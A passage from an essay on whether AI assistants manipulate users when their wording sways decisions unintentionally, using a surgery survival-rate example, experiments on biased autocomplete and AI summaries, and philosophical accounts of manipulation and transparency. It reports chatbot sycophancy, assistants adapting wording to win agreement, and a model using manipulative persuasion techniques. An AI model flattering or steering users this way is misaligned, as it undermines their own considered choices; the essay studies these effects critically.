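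Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied a more familiar setting, AI summaries in search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, they showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). That is roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the group to its 60th percentile in the direction of the summary.

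The effect on what people planned to do was smaller. Summaries about harms moved intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and support for policies by 0.23, while summaries about benefits moved them by 0.09 and 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Putting the summary at the top instead of in the middle slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. A person can think somewhat better of a product or treatment and still choose as before, so a change in attitude doesn't establish a change in decision. Benefit-focused summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI, and many who consult an assistant fit that description. The summaries also differed in which facts they included, so the experiment tests selection as much as wording.

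The largest of these experiments involved writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave people an autocomplete tool with deliberately biased suggestions while they wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the tool's position. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news digest. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted.

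Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people, either before or after they wrote, but neither warning reduced the shift. The same suggestions had less influence as static text than as live autocomplete, so part of the effect came from people working the suggestions into their own writing. That part may well apply to someone who asks an assistant to help write a message to the surgeon, though probably not to someone who only reads an answer about surgery.

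### What would the user have done otherwise?

Every figure so far depends on a comparison, and a 2026 *Science* paper on sycophancy shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Chatbots in the study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In several experiments, participants who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were afterwards more convinced that they were right, and less inclined to apologise, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

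The paper concluded that sycophancy is "both prevalent and harmful". Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), objects that harm depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. The humans behind the 49% figure were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people with a grievance turn to someone that critical; they talk to a spouse or a friend, who may take their side more readily than any chatbot.

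Tappin's point applies well beyond flattery. He cites an experiment in which people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as people who searched the web. His point also applies to summaries. Alessa and colleagues compared an AI summary with the review it was based on, but a shopper without the summary might read six reviews, or only the star rating. When a reviewer asked whether people would summarise any more faithfully than the AI, Alessa and colleagues conceded that they couldn't tell from their study.

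The objection is right about whether people are better off with assistants than without them, but it doesn't settle whether a particular wording influences a decision. In the surgery case, if the surgeon would also have said that 90% of patients survive, then consulting the assistant made no difference, and on Tappin's comparison its wording did no harm. But the user would still have been less inclined to accept surgery if the assistant had said that 10% die. The comparison between wordings is the useful one for a designer, who can choose how the assistant states a risk but not what a user's surgeon or spouse says. Tappin allows for this, saying that no comparison is intrinsically more correct than another and that each serves a different purpose.

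### From planted slants to unplanned ones

Readers respond to the text they see and usually don't know how it was produced. If a summary that lists only benefits changes people's attitudes when a researcher wrote it, the same summary should change them just as much when a model produced it without anyone intending the slant. Experiments in which researchers plant a framing are therefore good evidence that accidental framings can influence people, provided the text is similar.

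In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave writers an autocomplete tool that suggested strongly opinionated text about social media. They describe the tool as an "analytic extreme", an exaggerated case that makes a mechanism easier to see. From 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions, they conclude that people stop developing their own ideas and start judging the tool's suggestions. Topics that the tool suggested tended to appear in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit. Even a bland suggestion can steer an essay, because it arrives before the writer has finished thinking and can replace whatever they would have thought of next.

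The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from planted slants to accidental ones. A planted slant usually appears in every suggestion and in the same direction. An accidental one may appear in one reply out of twenty-five, as with the summaries that turned bad reviews into good ones, and the next reply may lean the other way. The experiments set the frequency, strength and direction of the slant in advance, but we would need to know all three for accidental slants to estimate their effect on decisions.

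We also can't assume that the effect shrinks in proportion to the slant. A slant half as strong might have half the effect, or none if people ignore small differences in tone. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship is unknown. Strong slants can go unnoticed too, since most of Williams-Ceci's participants missed one that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided.

The failed warnings are only partly informative here, because those researchers knew that their tool was biased and could say so. A designer who has never measured an assistant's tendencies could warn only vaguely that its answers may lean one way or another, and there is little reason to expect that to work better.

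The direct way to measure the effect of an accidental framing is a split test like the one in version B of the surgery case, perhaps comparing the usual answer with one that gives both survival and death rates. BIT's experiment comes closest to this, and its mixed results would have been hard to guess. The same model made people less swayed by money they had already lost but more swayed by a worthless magazine offer.

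## Can influence be manipulation when nobody intends it?

In BIT's experiment, a worthless extra option drew people who had consulted the assistant towards an expensive magazine subscription, although BIT was not trying to sell it. Many people would call this manipulation if a salesperson had done it on purpose. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and therefore about whether influence that nobody intended can count.

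Most accounts of manipulation start from the idea that it is a kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that calling something manipulative usually criticises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. These questions are separate because an influence can be wrong without being manipulation. Writers such as Renzo and Gibert disagree about the second.

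### What makes an influence manipulative?

One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend the best-known version, in which influence is hidden when people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision.

Framing fits this view well. The user in the surgery case sees the words "90% of patients survive" but doesn't see that "10% die" would have been less encouraging. The user might be able to find this out easily, though, because asking how many patients die takes a few seconds, and a user who then feels less inclined to accept has noticed the effect. Whether or not the influence counts as hidden, the answer is the same in all three versions of the case, because the user reads the same sentence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's full definition, which Carroll and colleagues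 quote, does separate the versions, because it also requires that the influence be intentional and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. It includes version C, where the designer tuned the wording to produce the tilt, but excludes version A, where nobody foresaw the tilt, and version B, where the designer measured it and left it alone.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. The hidden-influence view also makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose two users in version C read the same tuned sentence, and one sees through it because they have studied framing effects. On this view, the designer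 manipulated only the other user, despite doing the same thing to both. Klenk adds that the view wrongly puts the burden on victims, because it implies that they could abolish manipulation by paying more attention.

Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary. They hold that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice fits neither description well, because guilt rather than argument moved her, and her father left her free to go.

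Other accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defined it in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something less relevant. Noggle's newer version (2025) calls all of these mistakes and adds another, which is giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. (Some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging, but the surgery case involves none.)

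It is hard to say what mistake the user makes in the surgery case. The user correctly believes that 90% of patients survive. The mistake is more plausibly one of attention, because the user may dwell on the ninety in a hundred who live and give too little weight to the ten who die. But a user who read the mortality wording might dwell too much on the ten, and we can't tell from the lung cancer experiment which group weighed the risk correctly.

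Noggle's 1996 account also depends on what the influencer regards as a fault. A well-meaning designer in version C may believe that patients are too afraid of dying during surgery and that the survival wording corrects this. That designer is trying to remove a mistake, so the account doesn't count the tuning as manipulation. Barnhill's definition doesn't require an attempt. An influence is manipulative if it makes people fall short of the same sort of ideals in ways that typically, or probably, go against their self-interest. The definition could therefore include version A, and how it classifies a case depends more on whether surgery would be good for the user than on the designer's intentions.

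Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons perfectly well. In Gorin's example, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she has worked out that they are the best way to win. Version C is similar if the designer is a hospital chain that would use the survival wording even on patients who would do better to wait. The habit in version A also fails to track reasons, since the assistant produces the same sentence whatever the user's circumstances, but nobody arranged this deliberately. Version B is borderline because the designer knows that the wording sways people regardless of their reasons and has decided to keep it. It is debatable whether deciding not to fix a failure makes it deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general difficulty that "reasons" could mean what would in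 fact be best for the user or what makes sense given the user's own beliefs and aims.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will capture every case. Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, so an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear examples. The core idea is operating a person like a mechanism. An influence comes closer to this if someone intends it to work that way, if it acts on the target's mind or exploits a psychological weakness, and if it is opaque, unwelcome or contrary to what people expect in the situation.

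Version A has a few of these features. The survival wording opaquely plays on a known weakness, but it would surprise nobody, because doctors quote survival rates all the time. Version B adds knowledge, which isn't on Cohen's list. Version C adds intention, which is on the list, so it ranks as more manipulative than the other two, but the cluster sets no threshold for where manipulation begins. This is less of a problem for Cohen than for most philosophers, because he doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. The cluster is less useful to a company that wants to know whether its assistant manipulates people.

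### How much intention does it take?

A designer in version C might argue that the assistant had to use some wording, so choosing the one that favours surgery can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with a story about Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a designer who picks a wording for its effect can't defend the choice by pointing out that every wording has some effect. The story also shows why intention seems to matter, since another passenger could have knocked the rival off the train by accident, with the same force.

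Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. The manipulator needn't be aware of this aim or intend to lead anyone astray.

Baron's account applies to the hospital chain that tells its assistant to encourage surgery and leaves the wording to the model. The chain aims to steer patients toward surgery, and it takes a known risk, since the model in Google DeepMind's experiments sometimes used manipulative techniques when it was only given a side to argue for. If the chain never checks how its assistant persuades patients, it manipulates them on Baron's account, even if nobody there has thought about survival rates.

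However, the account doesn't cover version B. That designer may be reckless for seeing the result and doing nothing, but isn't trying to get anyone to accept surgery.

In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, show her too little attention. The presents are an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne later goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but would probably also have to say that small children can't manipulate their parents, which few parents would believe.

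Joan resembles the assistant in version A, which had learned to use whichever wording got each user to agree to treatment. Both follow a pattern that makes sense only in light of a purpose, and both might fail to report that purpose if asked. But Joan's story is convincing because we readily believe that people have motives they haven't noticed. It supports the view that manipulators needn't know their own aims, without establishing that something with no aims could manipulate people.

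### When a machine picks the wording

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

One response is to insist that manipulation requires intention and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. This still leaves room to criticize the influence and the company behind it. A company that tells software to raise sales by any means has an aim and may be reckless about the means, so on Baron's account the company is a manipulator. Influence can also be harmful or negligent without being manipulation. But the view has a drawback when no person has the relevant aim. If a marketing department picks a sentence for one user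 because it works, and software picks the same sentence for another user because it works, only the first user would count as manipulated.

Another response is to use the word "manipulation" loosely. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence, which is a sensible way to note the resemblance without taking a position on whether software has a mind. But the term leaves open which resemblances matter and whether the usual objections to manipulation apply.

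The encyclopedia also credits this looser usage to Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson's *Manipulative Machines* (2022). In their own summary, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they make the stronger claim that algorithms really can manipulate people, and that saying so is neither metaphorical nor imprecise. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. It learns to show extreme right-wing propaganda alongside gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so we can't say the manipulation was really the engineer's.

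Pepp and colleagues accept that dropping the intent condition would count too many kinds of influence as manipulation. In one example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like an ex-partner he used to drink with, and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel in a way that bypasses his reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore require two things of a manipulative feature. It must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must partly explain why the feature is there. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the stranger's appearance isn't explained by its effect on Daniel.

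This condition separates the two assistants in version A. The one that adapts to each user relies on certain sentences because they got people to agree, so it manipulates users. The other quotes survival rates because medical writing does, which seems innocent. But if some doctors quote survival rates because this gets patients to agree, then that effect partly explains why the wording is so common in the training data, and so why the assistant uses it. The account needs to limit how far back such an explanation can go.

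Training on human approval complicates matters further. Suppose raters preferred the survival wording because it reassured them. Its effect on people's feelings would then help explain why the assistant uses it, but its effect on decisions about surgery would not, because the raters had no operation to decide about. If this kind of reassurance bypasses reason, the assistant might be manipulating users into feeling reassured, while the effect on their decisions about surgery would be a by-product.

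The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a different response, that an algorithm might be manipulative simply because its designer didn't take enough care to stop it from influencing users in manipulative ways. Version B would easily count as manipulative on this view, and Version A might too, given how long ago McNeil and colleagues published their result.

As a definition, this is circular because it assumes we already know which ways of influencing people are manipulative. It also means that if a careful designer and a careless one released assistants with the same habit, only the careless designer's assistant would be manipulative. A designer's care seems more relevant to who is responsible than to what counts as manipulation. The Cardiff University post separates these questions: the algorithm is the manipulator, and the company that makes it must take appropriate precautions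 before releasing it.

### Indifference instead of intention

Michael Klenk's indifference account begins with an ideal of persuasion, which is to influence people by showing them why they have reason to do something. Manipulators choose their methods without regard to this ideal.

Klenk's 2021 definition has two conditions. Let M be the manipulator, S the target, *m* a method of influence, and *b* whatever M wants S to do, think or feel. M's action is manipulative if and only if

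- (a) M aims to bring about *b* by means of *m*, and
- (b) M doesn't care whether *m* shows S any reasons that S may have for *b*.

Condition (b) concerns the choice of method, not whether patients have good reasons. A kind designer in version C may be convinced that most patients have good reason to accept surgery, but the influence is manipulative if the designer would have chosen the survival wording even if it did nothing to show patients that reason. Klenk says much the same about parents and paternalistic choice architects, who often care about people's reasons but choose whichever method works best. The account therefore counts such a designer's influence as manipulative, which Noggle's 1996 version did not.

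Klenk applies the definition to reminders in the meditation app Headspace. We should ask whether its designers would have sent these reminders even if they didn't show users any reason to be mindful. If so, perhaps because the reminders keep people using the app, they are manipulative. (The paper has the answers the wrong way round at this point, but its definition makes clear which is meant.)

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains two later changes. The first was to replace "carelessness" with "indifference", because readers had pictured someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan carefully. A fraudster who fakes a message from a child in distress may work hard at it, but wants the parent's money and creates the false belief only to get it. Hardly anyone deceives for the sake of deceiving, so Klenk thinks we should identify manipulators by the concern they lack rather than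 by a wish to mislead.

The second change was to replace intention with function, since "aims" in condition (a) sounds like a state of mind. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, has said that its creators knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, but the connection between what Parker intended and what any particular user saw is tenuous and hard to trace. Sometimes no such intention exists. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most successful. The site's owner wants more sales and may never have thought about how the winning design gets them. If that design makes a subscription hard to cancel, it has the function of locking customers in, even if nobody intended it.

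On this reading, an influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people in some way and the goal of revealing reasons doesn't explain how it does so. Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos for their effect on viewing and has no mechanism for checking whether a video gives anyone a reason to watch it. Purely accidental influence doesn't count, so a very tall person who intimidates others isn't a manipulator, and neither is Daniel's stranger.

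In the surgery case, version C is manipulative on this account, and so is the assistant that adapts its wording to get agreement. The assistant that repeats a common sentence is not, because the sentence isn't there to get people to accept surgery. More surprisingly, version B is not manipulative either. Its designer is indifferent in the everyday sense, having learned that the wording sways patients and done nothing about it, but the account also requires that the influence have a goal, and the tilt in version B is a side effect. If the designer keeps the wording because the extra operations are profitable, the tilt helps to explain why the wording is still there, and we have good grounds for saying that the tilt has acquired a function.

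Whether function improves on intention depends on where functions come from. Klenk mentions both the use people plan for an artefact and its affordances, meaning what it enables people to do. If functions come from planned uses, we still need to know the designer's intentions. If they come from affordances, anything that enables people to do something has a function, including the survival wording in version A, which makes accepting surgery easier. Pepp and colleagues avoid both problems by asking whether a feature's effect explains its presence, and the indifference account would be better if it used the same test.

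### Does indifference cover too much ordinary speech?

People often speak to get something done, without thinking about showing others their reasons. Klenk illustrates purposeful influence with someone shouting "Hold the door!" The person shouting is probably thinking about the door, and would shout whatever worked. Klenk also concedes that a great many economic interactions will count as manipulative, because sellers don't set out to reveal buyers' reasons.

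Dressing up for a job interview is a harder case. Klenk uses it as evidence against the view that manipulation is whatever lies between rational persuasion and coercion, because dressing up lies there but doesn't look like manipulation. But candidates wear suits to make an impression, and would do so whether or not a suit revealed anything about their ability to do the job. Dressing up therefore seems to meet the indifference account's definition of manipulation too, so the account has the same problem as the view it was meant to replace.

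The problem is worse for AI. In 2021 Klenk suggested that most AI systems can't understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. If so, they may be unable, even in principle, to influence people without manipulating them. That premise is hard to accept for assistants that can explain why a particular patient might prefer to wait. Klenk recognised in 2024 that the conclusion would also make the account useless for design, because a definition under which all generative AI is manipulative can't be used to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

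Klenk replies that "manipulative" need not be a criticism. Parents manipulate young children and often do nothing wrong by it, so we can count much behaviour as manipulative and then judge each case separately. This view is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful. People who ask whether an assistant manipulates its users generally want to know whether something is wrong, and if Klenk is right, they couldn't learn that from a "yes".

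A better reply builds on Klenk's remark that a recommender system is unconstrained in how it achieves its goal. Most speakers are constrained even when they aren't thinking about anyone's reasons. A surgeon may quote survival rates from habit, but would add the death rate on seeing that a patient had misunderstood. We could read condition (b) as a test of whether an influencer would change their method on learning that it obscured the other person's reasons. The surgeon passes this test, and so does someone who shouts "Hold the door!" but would ask differently if the shout worked only by frightening people. The candidate in the suit still fails, so even this version of the account has to accept that some manipulation is harmless.

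An assistant could also pass if its developers looked for and removed wordings that obscure people's reasons. The constraint would then lie in how the company trains, tests and corrects its model, and evaluators with enough access could check whether it exists.

Klenk instead proposes comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its goal had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy would suggest indifference. In the surgery case, an answer meant to reveal reasons would probably give both the survival rate and the death rate, and the assistant gave only one. But a single answer is weak evidence of indifference, since an assistant trying to be brief might also give only one rate. The comparison can also miss manipulation, because Gorin's politician uses the same arguments that a sincere politician would use.

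### Measuring intent or doing without it

Carroll and colleagues look for properties of AI systems that researchers could measure. They describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without committing to a definition. They treat intent as separate from incentives because a system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it.

Carroll and colleagues define intent functionally, much as Klenk reads aims, but their definition requires more. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility.

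Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed more specific criteria, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant in the surgery case had an alternative, because it could have quoted the death rate. But an ordinary chatbot can observe only what the user types next, not whether the user has the operation, so by these criteria it could intend at most that the user expresses agreement.

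Another method is to test whether the assistant changes its wording for users who react differently, as suggested earlier for the surgery assistant. If it makes whatever changes preserve its influence, it appears to be planning.

Carroll and colleagues find problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, and many criteria refer to a system's model of the world, which is hard to find in a language model. Without an intent condition, a definition of manipulation would include accidents. A system that tries random behaviours during training might once do something covert and harmful that happened to earn a reward, and never do it again.

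That is a good reason not to count flukes as manipulation, but the assistant in version A quotes survival rates day after day, even though neither the designer nor the system plans to influence anyone's decision. A definition that divides influence only into accidents and plans has no place for stable habits like this one.

Judging influence on the harm axis requires answering Tappin's question of what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues add that people will disagree about which changes in beliefs and preferences are harmful.

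Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that does not depend on mental states. An AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney's main argument is the practical one that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous, whatever is going on inside it.

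The standard measures people against their own considered choices rather than what is objectively good for them. An objective standard might allow, or even require, an assistant to exaggerate the health benefits of exercise. It would also leave developers or regulators to decide what is good for everyone. Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that researchers could put people in them, or close to them, and see what they chose.

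This standard is deliberately stricter than the one we apply to each other. We tolerate advertisers who show a product in its best light partly because we expect it and because people are roughly equal in their ability to mislead one another. AI systems may be far better at misleading people with true statements, and can produce such statements in enormous quantities. People may also trust AI systems completely. Tarsney admits to relying so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily route the car past particular billboards or restaurants.

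Under this standard, the wording in the surgery case can be manipulative in any of the three versions, depending on what the user would decide after reflection. Suppose a user would decline the operation after seeing both rates and thinking about them for a week. If the survival wording leads this user to accept, it is manipulative even in version A. For a user who would accept after the same reflection, the wording isn't manipulative, even in version C.

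This result is strange as an account of what "manipulation" ordinarily means, since by the same standard an honest doctor who passes on a mistaken survival rate could be guilty of it. But Tarsney is proposing a rule for AI systems, and a rule can usefully cover more than the ordinary word. A more serious problem is that even under semi-ideal conditions, information has to come in some order and wording. Some people might accept surgery whenever they read the survival rate first and decline whenever they read the death rate first, however long they thought about it, so they may have no settled choice for an assistant to lead them away from.

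*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) also distinguishes what it takes to manipulate from what it takes to be manipulated. On this view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. Othello could make the same complaint even if Iago turned out to be a robot. A user could therefore be manipulated in version A even though the assistant has no aims and its designer foresaw nothing. But the framing would have to violate one of the user's rights, so we would first need to know whether an unintended framing can wrong anybody.

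### Which versions count?

The table compares the accounts and splits version A into two cases. In the first, the assistant copied its wording from medical writing. In the second, it adapts its wording to get agreement. Version B, like the first case, assumes a fixed wording.

| Account | A, copied habit | A, adapts to get agreement | B, measured and left | C, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
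| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Only if it has intentions | No | Yes, if the user doesn't see through it |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if it has intentions | No | Only if the designer thinks it induces a fault |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Only if it has intentions | Unclear | Yes |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Slightly | More so | Slightly | Most |
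| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | No | Only if it has aims | No | Yes |
| Effect explains presence (Pepp and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | No, unless kept for the tilt | Yes |
| Indifference (Klenk) | No | Yes | No, unless kept for the tilt | Yes |
| Semi-ideal choice (Tarsney) | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

The strongest case for manipulation without intention is the assistant that adapts its wording to get agreement. Its influence is systematic, works by whatever means succeed, and continues because it succeeds. Pepp and colleagues' condition covers this assistant whether or not it has a mind, and still excludes Daniel's stranger.

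On the same condition, version B usually isn't manipulation, even though its designer knows more about the effect on patients than version A's designer and has had a chance to change it. Calling version B manipulation would blur the difference between using an influence and failing to remove one. If version B's designer has done something wrong, it is more likely a failure of care towards patients than manipulation.

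## Do transparency tests work when there is no hidden purpose to disclose?

If version B of the surgery case usually isn't manipulation, we need another way to explain what is troubling about it. One option is a transparency test, which judges an influence by whether someone discloses it, or could disclose it, to the person it affects. Most of these tests come from debates about governments that steer citizens on purpose. But the designers in versions A and B have no purpose to hide, because neither intended the tilt towards surgery.

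### Could the designer defend it in public?

Thaler and Sunstein take their test from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it the publicity principle. It bans a government from selecting a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its citizens. They argue that such a policy will embarrass the government if it comes out. Their more important reason is respect, because a government that couldn't defend a policy to the people it affects is using them as tools, much as a liar does. They recommend the principle to private companies too. The AI company Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar rule about influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

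In version C, a hospital chain that tuned the wording to sell operations would probably not want to explain this to patients. But a kind designer who believes that most patients need the operation might happily explain the tuning. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object to the principle on the grounds that someone can be willing to defend a policy that is straightforwardly paternalistic.

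Version A passes the transparency test too easily. If a journalist asked why the assistant quotes survival rates, the designer could say truthfully and without embarrassment that it probably picked up the habit from medical writing. We could also say that the test doesn't apply, since nobody selected a policy. Neither verdict helps the patient, who leans towards surgery just as much as in version C.

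In version B, the designer would have to defend the decision to leave the wording alone. "We found that this wording makes people more likely to accept an operation, and we kept it" sounds bad unless a good reason follows, such as that every alternative pushed people just as far the other way. We could stretch the principle to version A by asking whether the company could defend never having checked. These are good questions to ask a company, but they test its conduct, and a company with excellent answers could still have an assistant that sways patients.

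Thaler and Sunstein don't think disclosure is always enough. In a passage that Hansen and Jespersen quote, they consider a government that announces in advance that it will use subliminal advertising. They still tend to object, because the influence is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". This objection is about what the affected person can see, so it doesn't depend on anyone having a purpose.

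### Could the user notice the influence?

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) distinguishes disclosing a type of influence from making each instance, or "token", recognisable. A government that announces it will fight obesity with subliminal images has disclosed the type, but viewers still can't notice the images of people happily eating carrots in a particular programme. Customers in a cafeteria, by contrast, can see that the fruit is placed first.

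Bovens thinks nudges work best when people don't notice them, so he doesn't require the cafeteria to post a sign explaining its arrangement. He requires only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and expose it. This protects people who never agreed to a policy of nudging, since they can always decide to become watchful themselves.

However, Bovens's watchful person is supposed to identify the intention behind the arrangement, and there is no intention behind version A. The reason for the test still applies. People should be able to unmask influences they would object to, and a patient could object to being swayed by a wording whether or not anyone planned it. So we can drop the requirement to identify an intention and ask whether a watchful user could notice the wording's effect.

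A user can easily ask how many patients die, but can't tell from one conversation that the assistant nearly always quotes survival rates, or that people who read survival rates accept surgery more often. Somebody has to compare many conversations to discover either pattern. General disclosure is therefore more valuable for an assistant than for a cafeteria, where customers can already see most of what an announcement would tell them. The designer in version B could publish a notice that the assistant favours survival rates and that this wording leads more people to accept surgery, but the designer in version A doesn't know enough to write one.

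Hansen and Jespersen define a transparent nudge as one whose intention and means the person could reasonably be expected to work out as a result of encountering it. They combine this with a second distinction, between nudges that affect deliberate choices and nudges that change automatic behaviour, and give different advice for each combination:

| Kind of nudge | Example | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
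| Transparent, affects a deliberate choice | A picture of a fly in a urinal, which gives men something to aim at | Generally acceptable |
| Transparent, changes automatic behaviour | Calming music while passengers board a plane | Be ready to defend it publicly, and make complaints easy |
| Non-transparent, changes automatic behaviour | Smaller plates in a cafeteria | Tell people about it, and possibly get their general consent |
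| Non-transparent, affects a deliberate choice | Framing the risks of medical treatments | Generally avoid it unless the individual consents to that instance |

The surgery case resembles the example in the last row, which Hansen and Jespersen call "manipulation of choice". They are strict about it because patients deliberate about treatment and everyone then holds them responsible for the decision, even though somebody's framing helped produce it. Hansen and Jespersen don't count unintended influences, like those in versions A and B, as nudges. But the patient in version A is no better able to work out how the wording influences them than if the influence were intended, and others hold them just as responsible for the decision.

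Their advice to avoid such framing is hard to follow literally, because an assistant has to use some wording. They accept this, and describe a dilemma that fits version B well. A choice architect who knows that invisible details affect people can ignore those details, which neglects people's welfare, or use them, which fails the visibility test. Their example of relatively neutral framing is a ballot paper, possibly with the candidates in random order. An assistant could similarly give both rates and randomise which comes first. Across a million users the order effects would roughly cancel out, but each patient would still read one rate first and might be swayed by it.

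### How watchful does a user have to be?

Bovens doesn't say how alert or well informed the watchful person is. Ivanković and Engelen (2019) try to fill this gap in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*. They point out that an influence can be detectable without anyone detecting it, and that people detect some influences only afterwards. A driver who brakes for a fake pothole painted on the road soon sees the trick, and may not fall for it there again. Ivanković and Engelen put survival and mortality framing in a harder category because patients typically don't realise, even afterwards, that it influenced them.

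If the watchful person is an ordinary user making no special effort, the survival wording fails the test. Training everyone to be highly watchful might not change this. Ivanković and Engelen cite research by LeBoeuf and Shafir in which framing effects persisted even among careful thinkers. They also think constant vigilance would be a bad way to live, since people have better uses for their attention.

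Ivanković and Engelen propose that people should be able to become watchful when something matters to them. For this, citizens would need a basic education in cognitive biases, a public register of government nudges, a democratic debate about what those nudges are for, and experts who raise the alarm. Ivanković and Engelen say that greater watchfulness would help people resist influences that are "not intended at all".

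Education might well help, but a register can list only habits that somebody knows about, so it could include the one in version B but not the one in version A. People also cannot debate the aim of a wording that has none. Expert help looks more useful. Ivanković and Engelen single out physicians' framing as a case where even well-informed citizens may need it, and for an assistant it could come from outside researchers who compare the effects of different wordings.

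Ivanković and Engelen also draw on evidence that people tend to notice an influence when it pushes them against a strong preference. A patient who asks an assistant about surgery often hasn't formed a strong preference yet, so nothing about the answer would feel wrong.

Noticing an influence may not be enough to escape it. Coons and Weber imagine someone announcing that they are about to inject you with a love potion. The announcement doesn't make the injection acceptable, and may make it worse. Ivanković and Engelen reply to this objection that disclosure makes a nudge permissible only if it also lets people resist it.

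De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can also resist an influence without noticing it. A patient who habitually converts every survival rate into a death rate can escape the assistant's framing without suspecting that there is one. We should therefore check separately whether users can notice a framing and whether they can resist it.

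### Would users stand by the choice once they knew?

We care whether people can see and resist a framing largely because they might want to decide differently. Under the best adaptation of the transparency tests, an influence therefore passes if the person would stand by their choice after learning how the framing affected it. This test doesn't depend on a purpose, so it applies to all three versions of the surgery case.

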